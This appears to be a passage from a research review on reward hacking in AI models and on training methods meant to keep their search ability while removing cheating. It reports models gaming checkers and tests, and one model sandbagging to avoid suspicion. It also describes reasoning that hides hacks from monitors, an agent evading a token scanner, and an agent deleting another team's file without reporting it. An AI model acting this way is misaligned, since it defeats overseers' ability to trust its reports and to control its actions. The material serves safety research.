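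Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues couldn't tell whether the models were reusing loopholes that had earned rewards in training or whether reasoning training itself encourages gaming. A direct experiment would train copies of one model on the same mathematical problems, some with a checker that has almost no loopholes and some with a checker that has many. If only the copies trained with the second checker gamed more on unrelated tasks, the cause would be the rewarded loopholes. If both groups did, that would be strong evidence for the claim of disposition. None of the studies here included this comparison.

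### Whether o3 knew its hacks were unwanted

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, published in June 2025, gives reason to doubt that models game tasks only because they misunderstand what people want. If that were the cause, better understanding should reduce the gaming. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked o3 to write a fast program for a calculation. The program o3 wrote instead looked up the correct answer, which the scoring system had already worked out, and interfered with the timing.

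METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan fitted the user's intention, and it answered no each time. The program that played CoastRunners could not have answered such a question, since it had no information about races. On some other tasks, o3 reliably answered that its hacks were what the user wanted. The ten answers came after o3 had produced the plan, so they show that it could identify the conflict when asked, but not that it had identified it while planning.

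METR also added instructions to the prompt of one task and ran each version 20 times. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reproduces the results, given here as numbers of runs.

| Added to the prompt | Runs in which o3 planned a hack, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 |
| Use only methods the designer probably intended | 19 |
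| Do not cheat | 16 |
| Do not reward hack | 14 |
| The code will help Alzheimer's researchers, so take no shortcuts | 14 |

Differences this small could easily be due to chance. Instructions have worked better elsewhere, including for GPT-5 in ImpossibleBench. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models a set of cybersecurity challenges and found that a strict warning cut the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, although four models cheated more when warned. So $u$ depends on the wording, the model and the task.

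The same model can cheat far more often on some tasks than on others. METR detected hacking in 0.7 percent of o3's runs on HCAST, a set of software tasks, and in more than 30 percent of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. METR suggests that o3 may have hacked more on RE-Bench because it could read the whole scoring function there, or because the tasks were harder.

### Capable models that seldom cheat

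More capable models do not always cheat more. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026, reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated at ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the most capable public models, cheated in 0.8 percent of runs.

At the other end, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 percent of runs and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9 percent, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). Newer models cheated less than their predecessors. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1 percent of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1 percent, while Google's Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0 to 19.5 percent. The estimates are rough (the interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent), but errors of that size could not close a gap of 60 points.

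The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found no clear trend in either direction when it looked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests, where models must find a hidden piece of text without going outside a defined scope. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model sometimes attempted to cheat, but more capable models did not do so more often. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates for three successive OpenAI models across 475 runs of each. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1 percent, GPT-5.5 in 11.4 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6 percent, and chance could account for these differences. When AISI asked models about their cheating afterwards, they described it as wrong less than half the time, so o3's ten straight admissions to METR may not be typical.

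Rogero calls the results on capability and hacking rates mixed. A report by Cursor, which makes a coding tool, found that more capable models generally hack more, except for OpenAI's GPT models. Rogero reads ImpossibleBench as showing the same trend, except among Claude models. In SpecBench, more capable models hacked less. Rogero's verdict is more credible because a steady rise in cheating would have supported MIRI's long-standing warnings about advanced AI.

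The review does find that hacks are becoming more sophisticated. Early systems found simple exploits by chance, whereas in July 2026 OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to cheat on a test. This trend fits a rise in $a$, and it could make cheating more harmful even if the rate of cheating stays constant.

### What the rates leave out

The low rates for Astra are compatible with the rise in reward-seeking during o3's training. Gray Swan tested finished products, which developers usually give safety training that o3's checkpoints had not received. Capability training could raise $u$ and safety training could then lower it. AISI also concludes that cheating depends substantially on how developers train a model, not just on its capability.

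Some differences between developers seem to persist. Of the models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared, Grok 4 gamed the most and the two Claude models gamed the least. Grok 4.7 also did badly in Gray Swan's tests. But a good record on one set of tasks doesn't guarantee a good record on another. Rogero reports METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80 percent of its attempts at an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark.

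Strong models could also have low cheating rates because the tasks are easy for them. Suppose two models never cheat on tasks they can solve honestly, and both cheat on 30 percent of those they can't. If the weaker model can't solve 60 percent of the tasks honestly, it cheats on 18 percent overall. If the stronger one can't solve 5 percent, it cheats on 1.5 percent, though it is just as likely to cheat when it can't solve a task honestly. A fairer comparison would choose tasks for each model so that both solve the same share honestly. Rogero cites a study by Kunvar Thaman, which found that models that don't hack standard tasks may start hacking again on harder versions.

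Difficulty probably can't fully explain Gray Swan's result, though. Faisal describes one example in which an agent had to free space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion. Avoiding that mistake takes care more than exceptional skill.

Researchers also miss some cheating. METR compared two ways of finding hacks in the same runs by an earlier Claude model. A language model monitor found four hacks and a search for suspiciously high scores found three, with two hacks found by both. If each method misses hacks independently of the other, the estimated total is $4\times3/2=6$, so one hack probably escaped both. Subtle hacks are likely to escape both methods more often than this estimate assumes. The numbers are tiny, but they illustrate how a measured rate can be too low even when two methods largely agree.

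Kouremetis found a much larger discrepancy. When the prompt contained no warning, 37.1 percent of successful runs involved cheating. Two earlier audits of the same benchmark had found cheating in 0.3 percent of logs and 3.4 percent of successful runs, respectively. The earlier audits did not necessarily miss all of the additional cheating, because they may have covered different models and set-ups.

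Undetected cheating can bias the comparison in either direction. A capable model may hide its cheating better, making its measured rate too low. Højmark and colleagues mention a case from Anthropic's tests in which a Claude Mythos model obtained the correct answers without authorisation, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious.

But cheating also inflates the scores used to measure capability. In Kouremetis's tests, models passed 41.5 percent of the challenges on average but solved only 26.1 percent honestly, and cheating raised some models' scores as much as fivefold. If models were ranked by raw score, the ones that looked more capable would cheat more, partly because cheating had raised their scores.

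Planted loopholes make detecting cheating more reliable because the researchers know what to look for. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adds them to a leading set of computer tasks for this reason. A model can still use a loophole that nobody planted, and strong models are the most likely to find one.

Finally, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its Sol model in a simulation of over 54,000 internal tasks, but lists evaluation awareness as a limitation of its alignment results. Højmark and colleagues saw models recognise tests of reward-seeking and side with the user for that reason, and one reasoned that graders would reward it for doing so. A reward-seeking model could therefore appear not to seek reward. Recognising a test can also increase cheating, because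 a model may treat the test as a puzzle in which unconventional tricks are part of the challenge, as METR points out.

### Able to cheat and inclined to cheat

Separating $a$ from $u$ requires an experiment that changes only one of them. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) comes close, with 17 experiments on more than 20,000 agents built from six frontier models. The agents worked in teams and could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94 percent of the time after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat.

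Seeing a cheat shows an agent how to do it and also suggests that cheating is tolerated, so this result doesn't separate ability from inclination. In another set of experiments, Vaid showed agents the same cheat and changed only its label. Nearly all the agents copied the cheat when it was labeled as accepted, and a smaller majority did when it was labeled as rejected. The label contained no information about how to cheat, so the difference was in $u$.

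The effect carried over to new problems. Agents next faced a different problem with an empty record. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen only an empty record. The earlier cheat may have taught some agents a reusable technique. Still, the result suggests that many agents in the second group could have cheated but didn't, and that a low rate of cheating can depend heavily on what an agent has recently seen.

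Anthropic's Fable models show how high ability and a low rate of cheating can go together. Alpöge found the Jacobian counterexample with Claude Fable 5. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic's researchers could tell from that model's internal activity whether its environment was easy or hard to hack, and the distinction grew stronger over training. When they suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training. So a model that is very good at finding counterexamples also represents where the loopholes are. Yet a later version, Claude Fable 5.2, cheated in only 4.1 percent of runs in Gray Swan's tests. The two findings concern different versions, and a model can represent a loophole without planning to use it, but together they fit a high $a$ and a low $u$.

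The strong model in the earlier example cheated on 4.5 percent of its tasks, slightly less than the weak model, but it may be more dangerous than that rate suggests. If a teammate's cheat or an unusually hard task raised its $u$ from 0.05 to 0.5, it would cheat on 45 percent. The weak model finds a loophole in only 10 percent of its tasks, so it could never cheat on more than that, however willing it became.

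## Can training keep the search and remove the cheating?

Developers would like a model with a high $a$ and a low $u$, one that is good at finding things, including loopholes, but doesn't use the loopholes it finds. A training method separates the search from the cheating if it meets three conditions:

- The model uses loopholes less often.
- It solves problems honestly at least as often.
- Both results hold on tasks unlike the ones in training.

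The condition about honest work matters because a model can avoid cheating by giving up. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on programming problems and subtracted from its reward a penalty proportional to how suspicious its answers looked. With the heaviest penalty, 40 percent of the runs ended with a model that returned only wrong answers.

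Honest success also has to be measured against a fair baseline. A model that cheats throughout training gets little practice at solving problems honestly, so almost any method that reduces cheating looks effective by comparison. Wong and colleagues therefore trained the model on the same problems with the loophole closed and used that run as the baseline for the others.

### When cheating pays

The simplest method is to add a monitor that looks for cheating, and to subtract a penalty whenever it finds some. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses the incentives this creates when the monitor is imperfect. Suppose cheating succeeds with probability $p$ and honest work with probability $q$. Success earns $R$, the monitor catches a cheat with probability $d$, and the penalty is $P$. Cheating then earns $pR-dP$ on average and honest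 work earns $qR$, so cheating pays when

$$d < \frac{(p-q)R}{P}.$$

Suppose cheating succeeds 90 percent of the time and honest work 30 percent, with a reward of 1 for success and a penalty of 2 for being caught cheating. The threshold is then a catch rate of 30 percent. If the monitor catches 25 percent of cheats, cheating earns 0.4 on average and honest work earns 0.3. Under the update rule from the section on longer searches, with a learning rate of 0.1, the odds of cheating would still grow by 1 percent a step. If the monitor catches 35 percent, cheating earns only 0.2 and training gradually removes it.

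The formula assumes that a caught cheat keeps its reward and receives the penalty. If it also loses the reward, the threshold falls to about 0.21. False alarms raise the threshold, so if the monitor also penalises a share $f$ of honest attempts, $d$ has to exceed $f$ by 0.3. On a task that nobody can solve honestly, $q$ is zero and the original threshold rises to 0.45.

*hacktrace* (2026) shows how much the size of the penalty matters. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on programming problems, gave it 1 point for passing the visible tests, and subtracted $\lambda$ times a monitor's suspicion score, which ran from 0 to 1. When $\lambda$ was 0.5, a cheat that passed the tests with the maximum suspicion score still earned 0.5 points. Honest work succeeded in roughly a fifth of attempts, so cheating would have earned more on average even with a perfect monitor. After 120 steps, the model cheated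 in 81 percent of attempts with the HackTrace monitor and 53 percent with a rival one.

With $\lambda$ at 1, a cheat that the monitor detected with certainty received no reward. The cheating rate was still between 30 and 39 percent after 120 steps. With longer training, it fell to zero under HackTrace, and honest passes rose to 21.3 percent of attempts. Under the rival monitor, the model cheated in 50.9 percent of attempts and passed honestly in 12.5 percent, so a large enough penalty doesn't help if the model can cheat without the monitor detecting it.

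Developers don't need a penalty if cheating already earns less reward than honest work. *Single-Database Rewards Are Hackable* (2026) tested a model that writes database queries and could copy answers from a table planted in the database. After the researchers taught the model this trick, it read the table in 16.9 percent of test samples. Attempts that read the table earned an average reward of 0.65, compared with 0.88 for the others. After 60 steps of reinforcement learning with no penalty, the model read the table in 2.1 percent of samples, and its verified accuracy had risen from 8.1 to 15.4 percent. This was a single run, and the researchers say an informative test needs a hack that earns more reward than solving the task.

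### When the model learns to avoid the monitor

The incentive condition treats $d$ as fixed, but training can lower it. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI rewarded a model partly on what a monitor found in its written reasoning. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (Baum, Binkytė and colleagues, 2026) reports that this improved the model's behaviour under low training pressure, but that under high pressure the model kept hacking and its reasoning no longer revealed it. Developers who relied on the reasoning would have concluded that the training had stopped the hacking.

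Economists have studied the same problem in people who can hide their offences. Gans and Holden (2026) show in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* that stronger auditing deters some violations but also makes the remaining violators hide better, so auditors may catch a smaller share of them.

To illustrate with the earlier numbers, suppose an agent can cut its chance of detection to a quarter by taking precautions that reduce its payoff by 0.2. When auditors catch 12 percent of unconcealed cheats, the precautions aren't worth taking, so the auditors catch 12 percent of all cheats. If the auditors improve enough to catch 40 percent of unconcealed cheats, the agent loses more than it gains by cheating openly. But with precautions, its chance of detection is only 10 percent, and its expected loss is $0.2+2\times0.1=0.4$, less than the 0.6 it gains by cheating. The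 auditors' detection rate for unconcealed cheats has more than tripled, yet they catch a smaller share of the cheats that occur. To deter cheating, they would need to catch 80 percent of unconcealed cheats.

A much larger penalty would also work here, because some evidence survives the precautions. With a penalty of 20, catching 8 percent of unconcealed cases would be enough. Gans and Holden prove that no penalty works for every type of agent if an agent can erase the evidence and still have a net gain from cheating.

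Hiding its cheating doesn't necessarily put a neural network at a disadvantage. Wong and colleagues compared real monitors with an artificial one that no model could learn to evade, because it used the correct labels with some flipped at random. Passing the tests earned 3 points, code that compiled earned 0.5, and being flagged subtracted 3. With 10 percent of the labels flipped, a hack earned 0.8 points on average and an honest attempt about 1.25. The artificial monitor did at least as well as real monitors that were equally or more accurate before training. With the real monitors, most runs still ended in hacking.

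One of the real monitors was a language model that judged the code. Some of the hacks that fooled it were crude. In runs with this judge, 29 percent of hacks came with an explanation after the code, compared with 5 percent in runs without a monitor. The other monitor was a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Qwen first exploited kinds of hack that the probe had always missed, and later its internal activity shifted so that the probe missed more.

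The tricks also fooled judges that were not used in training. In three runs where the original judge's accuracy fell by 43 percent, the accuracy of three other language models fell by 30 to 34 percent. A second checker kept out of the search, as an earlier section recommended, therefore gives less protection if it shares the first one's weaknesses.

Wong and colleagues found that including easier problems, which raises $q$, made hacking less common. All the unmonitored runs ended in hacking on a problem set where the model initially solved 20 percent of attempts, compared with 60 percent of runs on a set where it initially solved 49 percent. Stronger judges and more sensitive monitors also helped.

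Wong and colleagues then tried these changes on a medical chatbot that earned partial credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. The improved judge reduced this kind of hacking by 23.2 percentage points, to the rate of a model trained without the faulty reward, and the answers were as accurate as before. This is a good result on the first two conditions. It also shows that the changes can work outside programming, but the medical chatbot was a newly trained model, so the experiment did not test whether one model's honesty carries over to a different task. They conclude that, across all their experiments, no method fully stopped hacking without some loss of performance.

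### Neurons to delete after training

A penalty can also push a model from one loophole to another. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers to reach a target, using each number once. With 2, 3 and 7 and a target of 13, one answer is $2\times3+7$. The model submitted both its answer and the code that tested that answer, so it could cheat by rewriting the test.

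The monitor detected only one kind of cheat, replacing tests with ones that always pass. After training with a penalty, the model never did this. Instead, in about 26 percent of attempts, it deleted the rule that each number may appear only once, and the monitor recorded no cheating.

Ward and colleagues propose a method that leaves the reward unchanged and uses the monitor to decide which part of the network learns from each attempt. They add two sets of neurons to the model, called "retain" and "forget". When the monitor flags an attempt, training adjusts only the forget neurons; otherwise it adjusts both sets. After training, the developers delete the forget neurons. Evading the monitor doesn't increase the model's reward, because a flagged cheat still gets its full reward.

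In Countdown, deleting the forget neurons reduced every kind of cheating to nearly zero. The model's success rate on a version of the puzzle with no loopholes was about 16 percentage points higher than before training, which matched the best of the other methods. This result comes closest to keeping the search while removing the cheating, since Countdown, like counterexample search, involves looking for an object that passes an exact test. The method also removed cheats that the monitor couldn't recognise. Those cheats barely appeared in training, probably because the model had already found an easier one that earned the same reward.

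The method doesn't always preserve honest skill. In some of Ward and colleagues' other experiments, the model solved fewer tasks than one trained with a penalty. If the model cheats on every attempt, it never practises honest work. Because unflagged attempts adjust both sets of neurons, some honest skill may also end up in the forget neurons and be lost when they are removed. That loss would show that the method had separated honest work from cheating badly, not that the two depend on the same abilities.

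A larger model, Qwen3-32B, learned by imitating recorded attempts at computer tasks, many of them cheats, and was then tested on 99 new tasks. When a prompt told the model to find ways around the intended solution, the version trained with routing never cheated, while the untrained version cheated in about 30 percent of attempts. Without that prompt, nearly every method brought cheating below about 5 percent, so the experiment provides little evidence about which one works best in ordinary use. Each method was also run only once.

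### Giving the model permission to hack

Another approach is to change what a hack means to the model. In inoculation prompting, developers tell the model during training that it may use the hack, or even ask it to, and remove this text before release. One such prompt, from *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), says that hacks help the developers test their training environments and that "Reward hacking is considered helpful, aligned behavior in this case."

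The idea is that a model which hacks with permission learns to follow an unusual instruction instead of learning to cheat, as it would without permission. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes this as moving the trigger for the bad behaviour to situations the model won't meet after release.

The best-known test is *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published in November 2025. They trained models on coding tasks that Anthropic used in real training. The models that discovered hacks went on to misbehave in unrelated situations, according to the summary by Golechha, Black and Bloom in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. When MacDiarmid and colleagues used inoculation, which meant telling the model in training that hacking was acceptable, it still learned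 to hack, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared.

This result bears on the claim of disposition because the models with and without permission practised much the same hacks, but only those without permission became worse elsewhere. What a model learns from finding a loophole seems to depend partly on whether doing so broke a rule. If that is right, searching for counterexamples, which breaks no rule, should be less likely to teach a model to cheat than the resemblance between the two activities suggests. But the permission seems to need to be in the prompt. *Shallow Beliefs* reports that training on invented documents, the technique Højmark and colleagues used to change o3's beliefs about its grader, doesn't give the same protection.

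Other studies measured whether inoculated models still hack when the prompt no longer permits it. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) trained Qwen 2 7B to imitate programs that were all hacks. Models trained with an inoculation prompt in the examples later wrote more correct solutions and fewer hacks than models trained without one. With two of the four prompts, the model did better than before training, perhaps because it learned correct syntax from the hacks without learning to hack.

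Reinforcement learning is a harder case because the model generates its own examples, and permission to hack encourages it to generate more hacks. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that two models trained with an inoculation prompt hacked on nearly every training attempt, but almost never after the researchers removed the prompt. That comparison counted hacks but not honest solutions. A model that hacks on every attempt gets no practice at solving the puzzle, so it could meet the condition about cheating but fail the one about honest work.

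Ward and colleagues counted both hacks and solved puzzles in their version of Countdown. Inoculation reduced hacking without eliminating it, and the model solved fewer puzzles than with gradient routing. When only half the puzzles had loopholes, inoculation did as well as gradient routing, probably because the other half gave the model the practice at solving puzzles without cheating that it had been missing.

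Researchers still disagree about why inoculation works. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites work by Riché and Warncke that attributes part of the effect to having fixed text in the training prompt, whatever it says. But in the 2025 experiments on imitation, instructions unrelated to hacking worked much worse, so the content must matter too. The 2026 paper also cites a finding that sentences resembling the inoculation prompt can bring back the bad behaviour, even if they mean the opposite.

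Anthropic used inoculation when it trained Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, but both models still hacked often on the impossible coding problems mentioned earlier. To tell how much inoculation helped, people outside the company would need versions of the models trained the same way but without it.

### Teaching reasons

Anthropic has also tried teaching models why they should behave well. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas. Misbehaviour fell to about zero on a test where the model itself faced fictional dilemmas. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs also helped, as did training on documents about Anthropic's constitution, its statement of how Claude should act and why.

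Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model directly on cases like those in the test. It then did better on the test but not on separate audits, so the test score alone would have been misleading. The result with the advice training is good evidence for the condition about unfamiliar tasks, because advising someone else is quite different from facing a dilemma oneself. But the test was about ethical conduct, not loopholes in a checker. A model that refuses to blackmail someone may still special-case a unit test, because doing so can look like a harmless shortcut.

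Baum and colleagues consider this kind of training an exception to part of their case against rewards. They argue that a reward can teach a rule only as a penalty, "doing X costs something", and that a model will break the rule when it has enough to gain. Documents that explain a rule don't attach a penalty to breaking it. But like rewards, they don't establish what the model will do when nobody notices, and Baum and colleagues point out that the good test results come from situations where someone would notice.

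In December 2026 Jack Lindsey, writing for Anthropic's interpretability team, said that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is more pessimistic than *Teaching Claude Why* might suggest, but the two are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues found that one kind of training carried over and another didn't. Together, the two accounts suggest that developers can't assume a method will generalise without testing the model on something quite different from its training.

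### Credit for stopping

If a task is impossible and stopping earns no reward, a model loses nothing by cheating unless someone penalises it. Gans and Holden prove a version of this, in which a cheat that takes no effort to try is never worse than stopping if the worst outcome of being caught is losing the reward for the task.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 fits this description. Baum and colleagues report that between 30 and 40 percent of the targets in OpenAI's test were impossible to exploit as intended, and that the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had usually been given one of these targets. Agents expected the scorer to check their methods and tried to defeat that check, but the scorer didn't check methods.

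A developer can change the incentive by giving credit $c$ to a model that stops and explains why. On an impossible task, with the same reward and penalty as before, cheating then pays when

$$d < \frac{0.9-c}{2}.$$

Without credit for claiming that a task is impossible, the monitor has to catch 45 percent of cheats. With a credit of 0.5, it has to catch only 20 percent. But the credit can also reward the model for giving up on solvable tasks. If the model could honestly solve a task 30 percent of the time, claiming that it is impossible would earn 0.5, while trying would earn an average of 0.3. The developer has to either keep the credit below the chance of honest success on tasks the model should attempt or check the claim. This matters a great deal in mathematics, where a model may have to try for days to find a counterexample and would miss it if it had learned to stop early.

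The best experiment on disclosure involved no training. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, gave eight models nine programming problems with faulty checkers, which rejected valid solutions or used wrong data. Each model tried every problem under all five conditions in the table below. The reporting tool let a model report such faults to an independent authority, and the written policy prohibited editing tests and hard-coding answers.

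| Added to the task | Attempts with hacking |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.6% |
| One sentence against hacking | 16.9% |
| Reporting tool | 15.0% |
| Written policy | 9.7% |
| Reporting tool and written policy | 5.3% |

With both additions, six of the eight models stopped hacking, and the two Gemini models accounted for all the remaining hacks. Gomez also measured honest success, using separate checks that credited correct programs even when the faulty checker had rejected them. The honest success rate was 50.6 percent without the additions and 52.5 percent with both. The uncertainty range for this difference runs from a loss of about 5 points to a gain of about 9, and the sample of nine problems is small.

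The models' weights didn't change, so neither did their ability to find loopholes. Gomez's result is therefore fairly direct evidence that $u$ can fall by a large factor with little or no loss of honest success. Letting models flag the problem and quit had a similar effect on GPT-5 in ImpossibleBench, but that benchmark couldn't measure honest success because its tasks had no honest solution.

Training could in principle make this behaviour permanent. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI proposed graders that reward agents for recognising broken tasks and stopping safely, but this is still only a plan. OpenAI has also trained models to confess their misbehaviour afterwards. Confessions help developers find cheating, but they don't remove the reason to cheat. Gans and Holden point out that a light penalty for confessed cheating may not deter it, while a heavy one gives the model a reason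 not to confess.

### Steering the model's internal activity

Researchers can also intervene inside the network, for example by weakening the signal described earlier that seems to track a task going badly. A monitor that flags a run whenever this signal reaches a fixed level would raise many false alarms. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues found that in 73 percent of the runs without cheating, the signal at some point reached the level at which cheating occurred in other runs. The change within a run was more informative, since in 85 percent of the runs with cheating, the signal rose beforehand.

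Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, built a monitor that compresses a coding model's internal activity into a few variables and tracks them as the model writes. Qu prepared the monitor on an early version of the model, without showing it any of the model's own hacks, and it still detected hacking after reinforcement learning had made hacking common. Steering the model with the same variables suppressed hacking and kept the honest solutions.

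Qu also used the variables to guide training, which led to less hacking and more honest solutions than unguided training. This meets the first two conditions, although unguided training is an easy baseline to beat, because a model that learns to hack gets less practice at solving problems honestly. Wong and colleagues' experience with probes is another reason for caution, because rewarding a model for what a probe reads can shift the model's internal activity until the probe no longer works. They avoided that shift by discarding flagged attempts instead of penalising them, but the model could still learn hacks that the probe did not recognise.

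Steering can also work like inoculation. Ward and colleagues pushed a model's internal activity towards hacking during training, so that training itself would move it less in that direction, and then removed the push. In Countdown, this reduced hacking but didn't eliminate it, and the model solved fewer puzzles than with gradient routing.

### Remembering the rules

Models may take some forbidden actions simply because they forget their instructions during long runs. The model that had disproved the unit distance conjecture stayed aligned for longer after OpenAI trained it to remember its instructions better. Unlike a penalty, this training improves an ability that honest work also needs, so it should help with that work too. But OpenAI gives no figures and doesn't report how the training affected the model's success at its tasks.

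Forgetting can't explain everything this model did. When it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions, a scanner blocked an access token. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them later. OpenAI reports that the model openly described this as a way around the scanner, so it hadn't forgotten the restriction.

OpenAI made several changes before it restored access, including adding a monitor that follows a whole run and can pause it. It had seen no serious evasion in the several weeks since. That is encouraging, but the memory training may explain only a small part of this result.

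### When the model thinks nobody will check

The condition about unfamiliar tasks is the hardest to test, because a model may behave well only when it expects someone to check. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) describes a model that could hard-code the answers to a test but doesn't, because it thinks a grader would probably catch the hard-coding. The model does what the developers intended, but for the wrong reason, and it might hard-code the answers if the grader were weaker. Testing on new tasks is therefore not enough if the model can tell that they are tests.

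Schoen and colleagues (2025) report that training against scheming reduced o3's covert actions from 13.0 to 0.4 percent across 26 evaluations unlike the training tasks, which is the kind of test this condition requires. But after training, o3 also mentioned more often that it was being tested, in 4.5 percent of cases instead of 2.3, and it behaved better when it thought so. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from recognising the tests. The increase in these remarks looks too small to explain most of it, unless o3 often recognised a test without saying so.

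Baum and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion. Suppose an email agent must never reveal private messages. One version always obeys, and another obeys except when nobody would notice. Wherever someone would notice, the two behave identically and earn the same reward, so training can't favour the honest version. Where a leak would close a deal and nobody would notice, the dishonest version earns more. A secret test only adds to the cases that someone notices. For the rules that matter most, Baum and colleagues therefore recommend making the forbidden action impossible, for instance by limiting what the agent can access.

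Their argument shows that tests can't guarantee good behaviour when nobody is watching, but not that every training method is equally bad. With gradient routing, for example, cheats that the monitor missed still earned full reward, yet they barely appeared in Countdown. Researchers can also compare methods without a guarantee. They could change what a model believes about its grader, as Højmark and colleagues did, and measure both cheating and honest success when the model believes that nobody will check. If one method led to less cheating than another under that belief, with the same honest success, it would be better even if neither produced a completely trustworthy model.

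## Can the search for loopholes be used to repair a specification?

Developers can also leave the model as it is and repair the checker, using each reported loophole as a counterexample. For about twenty years, computer scientists have similarly used counterexamples to write correct programs.

### Writing a program from its counterexamples

In *Program sketching*, Solar-Lezama (2012) uses counterexample-guided inductive synthesis to finish partly written programs. A programmer sketches the overall strategy, and an automatic search fills in the details.

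The method looks for a program that meets its specification for every possible input. There are usually too many inputs to try, so it keeps a short list of them and alternates between two searches. A synthesizer looks for a program that works on every input in the list. A verifier then looks for any possible input on which that program fails. If the verifier finds one, that input joins the list and the synthesizer tries again. According to a 2026 University of Washington lecture, the loop ends when either the verifier finds no counterexample, so the program is correct, or the synthesizer finds no program, so the sketch can't express a solution.

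Suppose we want a program that returns the larger of two non-negative whole numbers $x$ and $y$. The specification requires the output to be at least $x$, at least $y$, and equal to one of them. Programs may use $x$, $y$, addition, subtraction and "if", and the synthesizer always proposes the shortest program that fits its list.

| Round | Inputs $(x,y)$ on the list | Program proposed | Input that breaks it |
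|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Return $x$ | $(0,1)$, which gives 0 |
| 2 | $(0,1)$ | Return $y$ | $(1,0)$, which gives 0 |
| 3 | $(0,1)$, $(1,0)$ | Return $x+y$ | $(1,1)$, which gives 2 |

Once $(1,1)$ is on the list, the synthesizer proposes "if $x<y$, return $y$; otherwise return $x$". The verifier finds no input that breaks this program, and simple logic shows that none exists. Three inputs were enough to find a program that works for every input.

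Suppose that whoever wrote the specification had forgotten the third condition. The sum of two non-negative numbers is at least as large as either of them, so the loop would have stopped in round 3 and returned $x+y$. The verifier's result would have been correct, because $x+y$ meets that specification.

### Repairing a checker the same way

To repair the specification itself, the loop has to write a checker instead of a program, and the inputs that might break it are candidate solutions. In the earlier notation, we want a checker $C$ such that

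$$\text{for every } x,\ C(x) \text{ if and only if } I(x).$$

A checker can be wrong by accepting a solution that exploits a loophole or by rejecting an honest solution. Repairing the specification requires searching for both kinds of counterexample, because a checker that rejects everything has no loopholes but also rejects every honest solution.

In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) use language models to find and close loopholes in a benchmark's checker. A hacker gets up to three attempts to pass the checker without doing the task. If it succeeds, a fixer edits the checker to reject what the hacker did. A solver then tries the task honestly, and the edit is kept only if the solver passes. The loop stops when the hacker fails or after a set number of rounds.

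The researchers tested this on KernelBench, where models write fast programs for graphics chips. A submission's score is the reference program's running time divided by its own. One hacker model slowed down the reference, which made its own program appear 93,862 times faster. It had read the checker's code, and a hacker without that access failed to find the trick in 49 attempts. Gemini 3 Flash did all the hacking and fixing, but the final checker also stopped stronger models. The success rate of attacks fell from 76 percent to zero for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 61 percent to zero for Claude Opus 4.7.

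At first, however, the final checker also rejected every honest solution. To save time, Zhong, Segal and colleagues had used the reference program in place of a solver. The reference didn't need a standard function that honest solutions normally use, so it still passed after the fixer blocked that function. Loosening two of the new rules let 98 percent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest solutions and 92 percent of Opus 4.7's pass, and the attacks still failed.

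### Hunting for proofs of a falsehood

Proof assistants are a convenient place to search for loopholes because an accepted proof of `False` always indicates a flaw, so nobody has to judge what the designers intended.

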